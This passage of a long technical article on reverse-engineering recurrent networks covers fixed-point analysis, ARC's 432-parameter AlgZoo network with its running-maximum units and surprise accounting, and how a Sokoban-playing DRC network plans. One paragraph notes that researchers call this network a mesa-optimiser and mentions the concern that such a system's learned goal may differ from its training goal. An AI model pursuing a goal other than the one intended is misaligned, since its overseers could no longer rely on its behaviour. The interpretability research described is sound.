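Fixed points exist only for a particular constant input, so changing inputs make them harder to use, and noise is an extreme case. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. Each input created a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state followed, and the eigenvalues there predicted the frequency. Removing the input eliminated these fixed points. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* points out that the 15-task networks suit the method because their input stays constant within each period. Text changes at every word, but the method still worked on the sentiment networks because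 the average word was almost equivalent to no input. A network whose inputs move the state a long way may never come near its fixed points.

The theorem used to justify linearising also doesn't cover perfect line attractors, which can hold memories. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the theorem, which states that a network behaves like its linear approximation near a fixed point if the point is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1. A perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue of that size, but the paper notes that this has caused no major problem in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) adds that researchers choose the threshold for slow points subjectively, and that one linear approximation can't describe a region with several fixed points or a loop.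 It recommends fitting a low-dimensional nonlinear model to the network's activity instead.

Some computations happen while the state is far from any fixed point. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* describes networks that learn when a rewarded choice has changed. Their activity temporarily leaves its attractor states, and the paper leaves open how these departures fit into an account based on line attractors. The state can also slow down where there is no fixed point. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) analyses slow points that draw nearby paths into a narrow channel, through which the paths then drift. A search that accepts only true fixed points would miss these channels.

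Two networks can perform the same task with different fixed points. Mante and colleagues trained a second network on context-dependent choice with only strong evidence and no internal noise. It did not need to add up evidence for long, and it developed a saddle between the two choices instead of a line attractor. A third network, trained to report its accumulated evidence throughout the trial with growing urgency, had one attractor and a curve of slow points. All three networks used a selection vector to pick the relevant input, so that role varied less across networks than the arrangement of fixed points did.

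Langdon and Engel's networks suppressed the irrelevant input, so the selection vector is not the only solution. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* linearises each trained network around its own fixed points. Without this kind of comparison between networks, a researcher can't tell whether a role comes from the task or from one training run.

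## Tracing a circuit through the recurrent weights: a 432-parameter network

Most of the methods so far start with recordings of a network's activity. If a network is small enough, researchers can instead start with its weights and derive what each unit must hold. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers for people who want to try this. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and each is trained on a simple algorithmic task.

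The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to predict what a network will do from its internal structure. It thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It did not manage to fully understand the next largest one it studied at length, which has 432.

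### The task and the networks

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time, then report the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.5, −1, 2, 1, the correct answer is position 4. Each number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The networks use the plain recurrent update with ReLU and no bias terms, and the hidden state starts at zero. After the last number, the readout weights give each position a score, and the highest-scoring position is the network's answer.

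| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

The input does not indicate which step the network has reached, so its information about position must come from how the recurrent weights W change the state at each step.

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

ARC unusually defines an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of the error that training reduced or, for these networks, of their accuracy. A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from the network's structure instead of from its answers on examples. For a network that chooses among ten positions, 10% is already a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very poor one.

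Running the network on 1,000 random lists would give a much better number, but only by assuming that other lists resemble those 1,000. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity, applies the same rule to a network's parts. If two units are correlated on 100 samples, someone making a mechanistic argument cannot assume that they are correlated in general. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so the rule is more a guide than a strict test.

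A mechanistic estimate is also weaker than a proof. As ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains, a proof has to cover the worst case for every interaction between a network's parts. An estimate can rest on the assumption of no structure beyond what someone has identified, and it may change when someone identifies more.

ARC has two tests for these estimates. One compares their squared error with that of random sampling, for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 1,000 random lists is typically off by only 0.7 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle.

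The other test is surprise accounting, which measures how surprising the network's accuracy remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of one coin flip. The first term counts the checks that happened to work out, and the second counts whatever is still unexplained. ARC illustrates the method with an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

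| What someone has noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which usually gives "true" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too, so one half is the negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of the NOT gates is real, but stating it takes 15 bits and saves only about 15, so by itself it explains almost nothing. A correct label for a hidden unit can also explain almost nothing if stating it takes about as many bits as it saves.

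ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. For example, selecting one network from 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits.

### Ten parameters, then 32

With only two numbers in the list, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that always finds it. If we call its units p and q, the update and scores are

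new p = ReLU(q − p + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

score for position 1 = p − q

score for position 2 = q − p

After the first number, p holds x_1 if x_1 is positive, and q holds −x_1 if it is negative. Either way, p − q equals x_1. After the second number, p is therefore ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and q is ReLU(x_1 − x_2). For the list 3, 1, (p, q) is (3, 0) and then (0, 2), so position 2 gets the higher score. Each unit stores part of a number at the first step and part of a comparison at the second, even though the weights stay the same.

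The trained 10-parameter network has weights with the same signs but less convenient sizes. ARC first rescaled its units so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which doesn't change what a ReLU network computes. It then studied the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1. As long as the same units are active, this difference is linear in the inputs, and it always has the form

a x_1 − b x_2

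with a and b positive. The values of a and b depend on which units are active, which divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four wedges, only one unit is active at the end, and knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. In the other two, both units are active, and the network answers correctly everywhere only if a and b are equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048.

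This difference gives the error rate. The network should change its answer exactly where x_1 = x_2, but its boundary is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian at each end of that line. The two slivers between the boundary and the line together take up 1/2,048 of a radian of the full 2π. Pairs of normally distributed numbers fall equally often in every direction from the origin, so the predicted error rate is about one in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 lists. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to reach the same precision.

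The surprise comes from the checks along the way:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That a and b agree to one part in 2,048, in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost nothing remains unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. By that reasoning, ARC fully understands the network.

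Checking every wedge only works for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC considers even the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers with four units, too deep for this kind of explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The hand-built network above has an exact symmetry. Changing the sign of every input swaps the values of p and q, so a check on one unit also covers the other.

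ARC made two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it used its analysis to build an improved version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

### A running maximum in two units

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of units that it could understand separately. After rescaling the 16 units, which it numbers from 0 to 15, it found that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, they follow

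u2_t = ReLU(u2_(t−1) + u4_(t−1))

u4_t = ReLU(x_t − u2_(t−1) − u4_(t−1))

Let M_t be the largest of 0 and the inputs up to step t, so M_0 = 0. At step t, unit 2 holds M_(t−1), the maximum one step earlier, and unit 4 holds M_t − M_(t−1), the amount by which the latest input raised the maximum.

To prove this, suppose it is true at step t − 1. The two units then add up to M_(t−1), because the rise plus the old maximum gives the current one. At the next step:

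1. Unit 2 receives this sum. It is never negative, so ReLU leaves it alone and unit 2 holds M_(t−1).
2. Unit 4 receives x_t − M_(t−1). If the new number is larger than the maximum so far, the unit holds the difference. Otherwise ReLU sets it to zero. In both cases the result is M_t − M_(t−1).

Both units start at zero, so the claim is true at the start and therefore at every later step. For the list 0.5, −1, 2, 1, they hold these values:

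| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x_t | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum so far, M_t | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Unit 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A single ReLU unit can't compute the larger of two numbers, so the network uses two units. The larger of M and x equals M + ReLU(x − M), so unit 4 can compute the second term and unit 2 can add it one step later. The current maximum is the sum of the two units.

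The equations also predict the effects of ablating each unit. If we hold unit 4 at zero, unit 2 receives no input and the network stores no maximum. If we hold unit 2 at zero, unit 4 still responds to new numbers, but the network retains each one for only one step. The weights show that unit 4 measures each rise and unit 2 adds up the rises, whereas the ablation results alone might suggest that both units store the maximum.

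### Maxima that leave one number out

Units 7 and 6 take their recurrent input almost entirely from units 2 and 4, and both subtract the latest number. Unit 7 reads the sum of the two units, while unit 6 reads only unit 2:

u7_t = ReLU(u2_(t−1) + u4_(t−1) − x_t) = ReLU(M_(t−1) − x_t)

u6_t = ReLU(u2_(t−1) − x_t) = ReLU(M_(t−2) − x_t)

For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Unit 7 therefore holds M_t − x_t, the distance from the latest number up to the maximum. Unit 6 holds the same distance for a maximum that leaves out x_(t−1). Because of its delay, unit 2 has not yet taken in x_(t−1) at step t − 1, so unit 6 compares x_t with the maximum of the numbers up to x_(t−2).

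Unit 1 reads all four of these units:

u1_t = ReLU(u2_(t−1) + u4_(t−1) + u6_(t−1) − u7_(t−1) − x_t)

The first two terms add up to M_(t−1). At step t − 1, unit 7 holds M_(t−1) − x_(t−1), and unit 6 holds the maximum without x_(t−2), also minus x_(t−1). Subtracting unit 7 from unit 6 cancels x_(t−1), and adding M_(t−1) cancels the ordinary maximum. This leaves the maximum up to step t − 1 without x_(t−2). Unit 1 compares this with x_t, so it holds the maximum without the number from two steps back, again minus the latest number.

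For the same list as before, the three units hold:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 7, nothing left out | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 6, previous number left out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1, number two steps back left out | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

At step 4 the latest number is 1, so adding 1 to each value gives maxima of 2, 1 and 2. The maximum stays at 2 when the second number is left out but falls to 1 when the third is left out, so the third number must be the largest and the second-largest value must be 1.

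Another unit with the same incoming weights as unit 1, but with input from unit 1 in place of unit 6, would leave out the number from three steps back. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima, each leaving out a different number. The network has 22 hidden units and finds the second-largest number in 99% of lists, which is better than the trained network.

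The ten maxima that the hand-built network stores identify the largest number and give the value of the second-largest, but they don't show where the second-largest is unless it came last. The rest of the hidden state has to supply its position.

The maxima also never fall below 0, so they lose the second-largest value when it is negative. This happens when at most one of the ten numbers is positive, as in 11 of every 1,024 lists, or about 1%. That is close to the hand-built network's error rate, but ARC doesn't break down the errors, so the match may be a coincidence.

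The trained network has 16 units, too few to copy the hand-built 22-unit design, and ARC could not match most of them to units in that design. ARC's derivation covers five of the 16. Most of the other eleven have dense connections.

### What readers found in the other units

Several readers took up the problem in the comments on ARC's post. Their findings are informal, and the readers described them as incomplete.

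One reader, replying to ARC, recorded what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network and fitted a formula to it:

recurrent input ≈ a(δ) M + b(δ) max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since M arrived. Each unit has its own coefficients a and b for each value of δ. The formula had an R² of 0.992 overall, but only about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

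For three of the four units, ARC's derivation explains why such a formula should fit. A maximum that leaves one number out equals M, unless the missing number is the largest, in which case it equals S (or 0 if S is negative). If the weights were exactly whole numbers, the recurrent inputs would be:

| Unit | Largest number just arrived | Largest arrived one step ago | Largest arrived earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
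| 7 | M | M | M |
| 6 | max(S, 0) | M | M |
| 1 | M | max(S, 0) | M |

The fit adds unit 8, which ARC's derivation does not cover. But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce these coefficients, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

Martin Keane studied the whole network and found that removing almost any unit reduced its accuracy dramatically. In the Wikipedia network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, by contrast, only two of 1,300 units stood out when removed. With only 16 units to distinguish ten positions, the smaller network probably has little room for redundant units. The running-maximum circuit suggests another reason. Units 1, 6 and 7 all depend on units 2 and 4, so removing either unit 2 or unit 4 disrupts the other three. Ablation therefore doesn't help much in telling this network's units apart.

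Keane instead sorted the units by their behaviour and their recurrent weights into comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons, with units 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Keane called the division notional and didn't say in the comments which units belong to which group. Keane described the comparators most clearly. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, ReLU zeroes a different set of comparators for each gap between the two. When the second-largest comes first, ReLU zeroes all of the comparators when the largest arrives. Keane also found that unit 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, which agrees with ARC's derivation.

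To see the rest of the mechanism more clearly, Keane set every number in the list to zero except the two largest. The network then answered every list correctly. Its hidden state moved further along a spiral with each step, and the readout weights converted the angle into scores for the ten positions. Since every list has ten numbers, how long ago a number arrived determines its position, so the angle encodes both.

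The spiral has the same main shape whichever of the two numbers comes first, so it can't by itself determine which position to report. Keane found that a shift in the state, about a quarter as large as the spiral, makes the distinction. When the largest number comes first, the shift lowers the score of the earlier position and raises that of the later one. Reversing the order reverses the shift. The spiral and the shift lie in the same few directions of the hidden state, so a search for separate subspaces that store positions and order would probably fail.

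### One linear map for each pair of positions

Keane then turned the network into a set of linear ones. Once we know which units are active at a step, we can replace ReLU with a diagonal matrix D_t, with 1 for every active unit and 0 for the rest. If the later of the two large numbers arrives at step k and the remaining inputs are zero, the final state is

h_10 = D_10 W D_9 W … D_(k+1) W h_k

The product of these matrices is a single linear map from the state at step k to the final state. The map differs for every pair of positions, because the positions determine which units are active. Keane found that the pattern of active units was quite stable after a large input, which makes the approach practical.

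The maps fall into two groups:

| Order of the two numbers | Spectral radius of the map | Directions that determine the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 0.76 to 1.05 | Three account for 94–98% of the variation |
| Second-largest first | 1.37 to 2.91 | One accounts for 87–93% |

The spectral radius is the size of a map's largest eigenvalue. The network applies each of these maps just once, and they cover different numbers of steps, so the radius is only a rough guide to how much the state grows. The difference between the orders is still large enough to support Keane's view that the network treats them differently. It also fits the behaviour of the comparators, which respond to the gap between the numbers in one order and all shut off in the other.

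So the recurrent weights have no single role in storing a position. The order in which the two largest numbers arrive determines which units are active, and therefore what effect the weights have.

### Why this is not yet an explanation

A reply in the thread asked Keane to turn the account into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with the linear maps but was unsure whether they met the request.

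The maps don't yet give the number ARC wants. They describe lists in which eight of the ten numbers are zero, and the network makes no mistakes on those lists. On ordinary lists it is wrong 4.7% of the time, so the errors must involve the other eight numbers. An estimate would require working out how those numbers change the scores, and how often the change is large enough to give the wrong position the highest score.

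ARC's own derivation has a different gap, because it rounds the weights and does not account for the resulting small errors, which can build up over ten steps. Suppose unit 2 kept only 0.98 of its value at each step. If the largest number came first, its stored value would be 15% too low by step 10, and a smaller number could register as a new maximum. ARC notes that the errors become more significant in units that combine several others, such as unit 1.

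ARC also can't check every region, as it did with the 10-parameter network. Sixteen units over ten steps have up to 2^160 patterns of activity, although many of these can't occur. The surprise of checking so many cases would far exceed the information in the weights, which is about 14,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. Training can't have put more optimisation into the network than its weights can hold, so checking them all would not count as understanding. ARC expects that a solution will have to combine features like the running maximum with the symmetry arguments it used on the 32-parameter network, and that an algorithm will have to find most of the solution.

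ARC's standard is stricter than most because it tests whether the known roles account for the whole network's performance. The derivation shows what five of the 16 units hold and how they compute it, which is more than researchers know about most units in larger networks. That may be enough to predict the effect of changing unit 4, but five correct roles may still leave most of the network's performance unexplained.

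ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One good estimate could be luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. It also provides five more networks with the same design, and a good method should work on those too. ARC says it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

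No solution seems to have appeared. The closest later result is ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), which studies layered networks with random weights. Its method tracks an approximate distribution of the units' activity from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

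The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular, more complicated relationships between units important, and the method would need advice about which ones to track, which ARC does not yet know how to produce. The researcher at ARC writes that ARC has no non-trivial example of such structure that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

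## Worked example: a puzzle-playing network that plans

DRC(3,3) is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It has about 3,000 times as many parameters as ARC's 432-parameter network, yet researchers have labelled most of its hidden state and worked out much of how it plans. They hold their explanation to a looser standard than ARC does, since they don't try to deduce the network's success rate from its weights.

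In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network's training levels have four boxes on a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge.

### The network and the early evidence of planning

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden units form a grid that matches the board. DRC(3,3) has three layers, each with 32 channels, and a channel holds one hidden value for each square. To update a channel, the network applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every square. The kernel covers only that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

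The hidden state has 9,600 values on a 10 × 10 board, but because the network applies the same kernels at every square, researchers need only 96 labels, one per channel.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set when they made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it extra time to compute before the board changed. A search procedure would also benefit from extra time, but this result doesn't show how the network uses it.

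Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a similar network, using its hidden values at a single square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent, the piece that the network moves, would next step onto the square. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Over the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that also used the hidden values at neighbouring squares did hardly any better, so the network stores this information at the square it concerns.

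Bush and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the hidden state to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released the DRC(3,3) network that later work analyzed. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step slightly reduces its reward. When they made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared, which suggests that it circles to gain time for planning.

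These probes show that the network has a plan and uses it, but not how it makes one. Bush and colleagues suggested, based on pictures of the probed plans, that the network searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. This two-way search is harder to discover than the plan. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The agents recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings on average, but not the two-way search.

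### Roles for 96 channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, read the channels directly instead of training probes. They inspected every channel and labelled it by what it responds to:

| Role | Channels | What activity at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
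| Combined path | 29 | Movement in any of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | A target or, in some channels, a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. Some channels indicate a move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one. Many are shifted relative to the board by a square or two, so the researchers had to find each channel's offset before they could interpret its pattern.

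The researchers checked the labels by predicting each channel's values with a linear formula. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66 when the formula included future moves, but only 0.21 when it used the current board alone. These channels therefore carry information about future moves, although the labels leave much of their activity unexplained. Some of the unexplained activity may come from plans that the network computed and then discarded, which never show up as moves.

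### Two boxes crossing one square

Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps, and others hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because the agent may push two boxes through the same square in different directions. Suppose it will push one box right through a square and later push another box down through it:

1. Before the first push, a short-term "right" channel is active at the square. A long-term "down" channel holds the second push.
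2. The "right" channel keeps the input gate of the short-term "down" channel nearly shut, so the second push can't enter it yet.
3. After the first push, the network sees the new board. Kernels that detect the agent and the boxes cancel the completed move.
4. The input gate opens, and the second push passes from the long-term channel into the short-term one.

Someone who looked only at the short-term channels before the first push would conclude that the network had not planned the second.

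The number units in the Wikipedia network also hold a value until it is needed, but they hold it in the cell, behind a closed output gate. The cell matters much less in DRC(3,3). When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by 21%, whereas the network solved no levels when they did the same to the hidden state.

### Erasing a channel's memory

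Setting a channel to zero removes both what it remembers and what it works out from the current board. To remove only the memory, Taufeeque and colleagues used a different ablation:

1. Start a copy of the network from an empty state and run it on the previous board for one step.
2. Copy the resulting values into the chosen channels and leave the other channels alone.
3. Let the network continue with the current board.

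The chosen channels then contain what the network can compute from a single look at the board, but nothing from before that.

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row compares equal numbers of channels, because erasing 59 channels might do more harm than erasing 37 whatever they contain. Erasing path channels still did about four times as much harm. The 10.5% loss from erasing the other channels shows that they also hold some useful information.

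The network's memory saves it from starting its plan again before each move. The memory can't be supplying facts about the past that the network would otherwise lack, since the whole board is visible at every step. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, found further evidence of this role in similar agents that make only one pass through their layers per move. Using the probes of Bush and colleagues, they found that a two-layer agent began with a less complete plan than a four-layer agent but caught up over the next few moves. The two agents performed almost equally well.

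### Steering the agent through its channels

To test whether the network acts on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels' values on 10,000 moves and counted how often they could make the agent take a different move of their choice. For comparison, the table includes the best-case scores of the 2024 probes:

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
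| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output. The agent-movement channels scored only 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that the test included moves where it was. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the test without those moves would show whether it is correct.

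The channels did better than the probes, although for boxes the gap was within the margins of error. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes gave weight both to the path channels and to channels that merely correlate with the same moves.

### From roles to an algorithm

The labels made it possible to interpret the kernels that connect one path channel to another. Take a single row of eight squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 8. If the agent pushes the box right from square 1, the box will be on square 2, so the plan should include a push to the right from there too. A kernel can add this by copying the activity of the "right" channel one square to the right. From the other end, a box can reach the target from square 7, and it can reach square 7 from square 6. A second kernel can therefore copy the activity one square to the left:

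| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | | → | target |
| One extension | → | → | | | | → | → | target |
| Two extensions | → | → | → | | → | → | → | target |
| Three extensions | → | → | → | → | → | → | → | target |

Working from both ends takes three extensions in this example, whereas working from the box alone would take six.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan-extension kernels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), the published version of their paper, describes the kernels as part of a transition model, a rule that gives the new position after each action. The network learned this rule in training rather than having it built in.

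The full procedure has these parts:

1. **Starting a path.** Kernels that read the board place the first activity at boxes, targets and the agent.
2. **Extending it.** Plan-extension kernels lengthen the path in both directions. Strong kernels continue it in a straight line, and weaker ones make it turn.
3. **Stopping it.** Signals from walls and other obstacles, or from the target, keep the path from growing any further.
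4. **Pruning it.** Obstacles also produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path until it fades.
5. **Settling conflicts.** At each square, short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, and the strongest wins.
6. **Choosing a move.** The agent-movement channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand behind the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's square.

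Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated pruning on a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative hidden values, which this network's output gate can produce because it ranges from −1 to 1, spread from the second wall back towards the junction, and the plan switched to the other branch. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall.

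They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at points where a path had faded next to a negative value. It prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as suppressing a competing direction.

They tested how the network settles conflicts on a level with two equally good routes. In the intact network, the route that was slightly stronger at first soon suppressed the other. After they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so they can store a later push at a square without suppressing an earlier one.

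The clear pattern of copying activity forwards and backwards appears when the researchers average the kernels over many channels, but most individual "down" kernels don't show it clearly. The average may describe what the channels do together, but we can't use it to determine what each connection is for.

### Does the network compare plans?

A standard search program scores each plan and picks the best. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity in the path channels also works as a score, because it determines which paths survive. But the score doesn't measure the length of a path. In one test, they gave the network two unfinished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, whose straight final stretch reached the target with stronger activity. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.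 It normally chooses short routes because they tend to connect first.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by comparing plans. The competition at individual squares may explain why they found none, since the network can choose between two routes without computing an overall value for either.

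The disagreement matters because the team that studied the network now presents it as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. AI safety researchers worry that such a system's goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Whether this network qualifies depends on how broadly one defines "comparing plans". The team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe what it found as "sort of a value function".

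### Stretching the plan over a larger board

The account also predicts how the network should fail on larger boards. If each extension passes on slightly too little activity, a long path will fade before its two ends meet. A 10 × 10 board rarely requires long paths, so training would not have corrected the shortfall.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw the activity fade in this way on a 40 × 40 level with many dead ends. The network's final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers used a probe to read the next move from the hidden state. When they multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the paths reached further and the network solved the level. It also solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop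 at 1.4.

This is good evidence that fading caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about which kernels were responsible, because scaling only the path channels' kernels didn't work as well. The unlabelled channels may therefore contribute to long paths in ways the account doesn't describe.

### Why the channels were readable

Convolution solves half of the coordinate problem because the network applies the same kernels at every square, which ties each value to a place on the board. An ordinary LSTM has no such constraint and could spread information about one square across all its units.

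However, the gates and tanh, not the convolution, favour single channels over mixtures of them, as in any LSTM. The layers that read the board have no nonlinearity, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these layers' weights by those of the gates they feed and interpreted the combined filters instead of single channels.

Sokoban also made the labels easier to check. A plan in Sokoban is a set of moves at particular squares, so the researchers could compare a label with what the agent later did at that square. Few tasks provide such a direct record of what the network was planning.

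It is therefore unclear how well the approach would work on other networks. When Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, the network solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. An ordinary LSTM also gained nothing from extra time, so it may not have learned a comparable procedure. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a convolutional network without recurrence and in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but both are also convolutional networks playing on a grid.

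### Four more networks and the remaining gaps

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same parts in four DRC(3,3) networks trained from other random starting points. They labelled channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves, which gave 28 to 36 box- and agent-movement channels per network, compared with 38 for the original network. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar plan-extension kernels, and most showed the mutual inhibition between directions. This comparison covers labels and weights, but not the ablations and interventions.

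In the original network, 21 channels still have no label. Some of them seem to matter on harder levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues believe they influence the agent only through the short-term path channels. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares, and nobody knows which kernels cause this.

The account also doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Other choices have no apparent benefit. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which plan the network follows, even when the new plan is no better.

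## Finding what recurrent language models keep in their state

The Sokoban network receives the whole board at every step, but a purely recurrent language model can't go back to earlier text, so it loses whatever its state doesn't keep. Transformers avoid this with attention layers, which store an entry for every earlier token and can retrieve any of them, but that store grows with the text, while a recurrent layer's state stays the same size.

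Hybrid models combine the two. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that most of them alternate recurrent and attention layers. According to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), hybrids often match or beat models with attention in every layer. Several families of open models now use this design, as Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, and Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, describe:

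| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 24, Gated DeltaNet | 8 |
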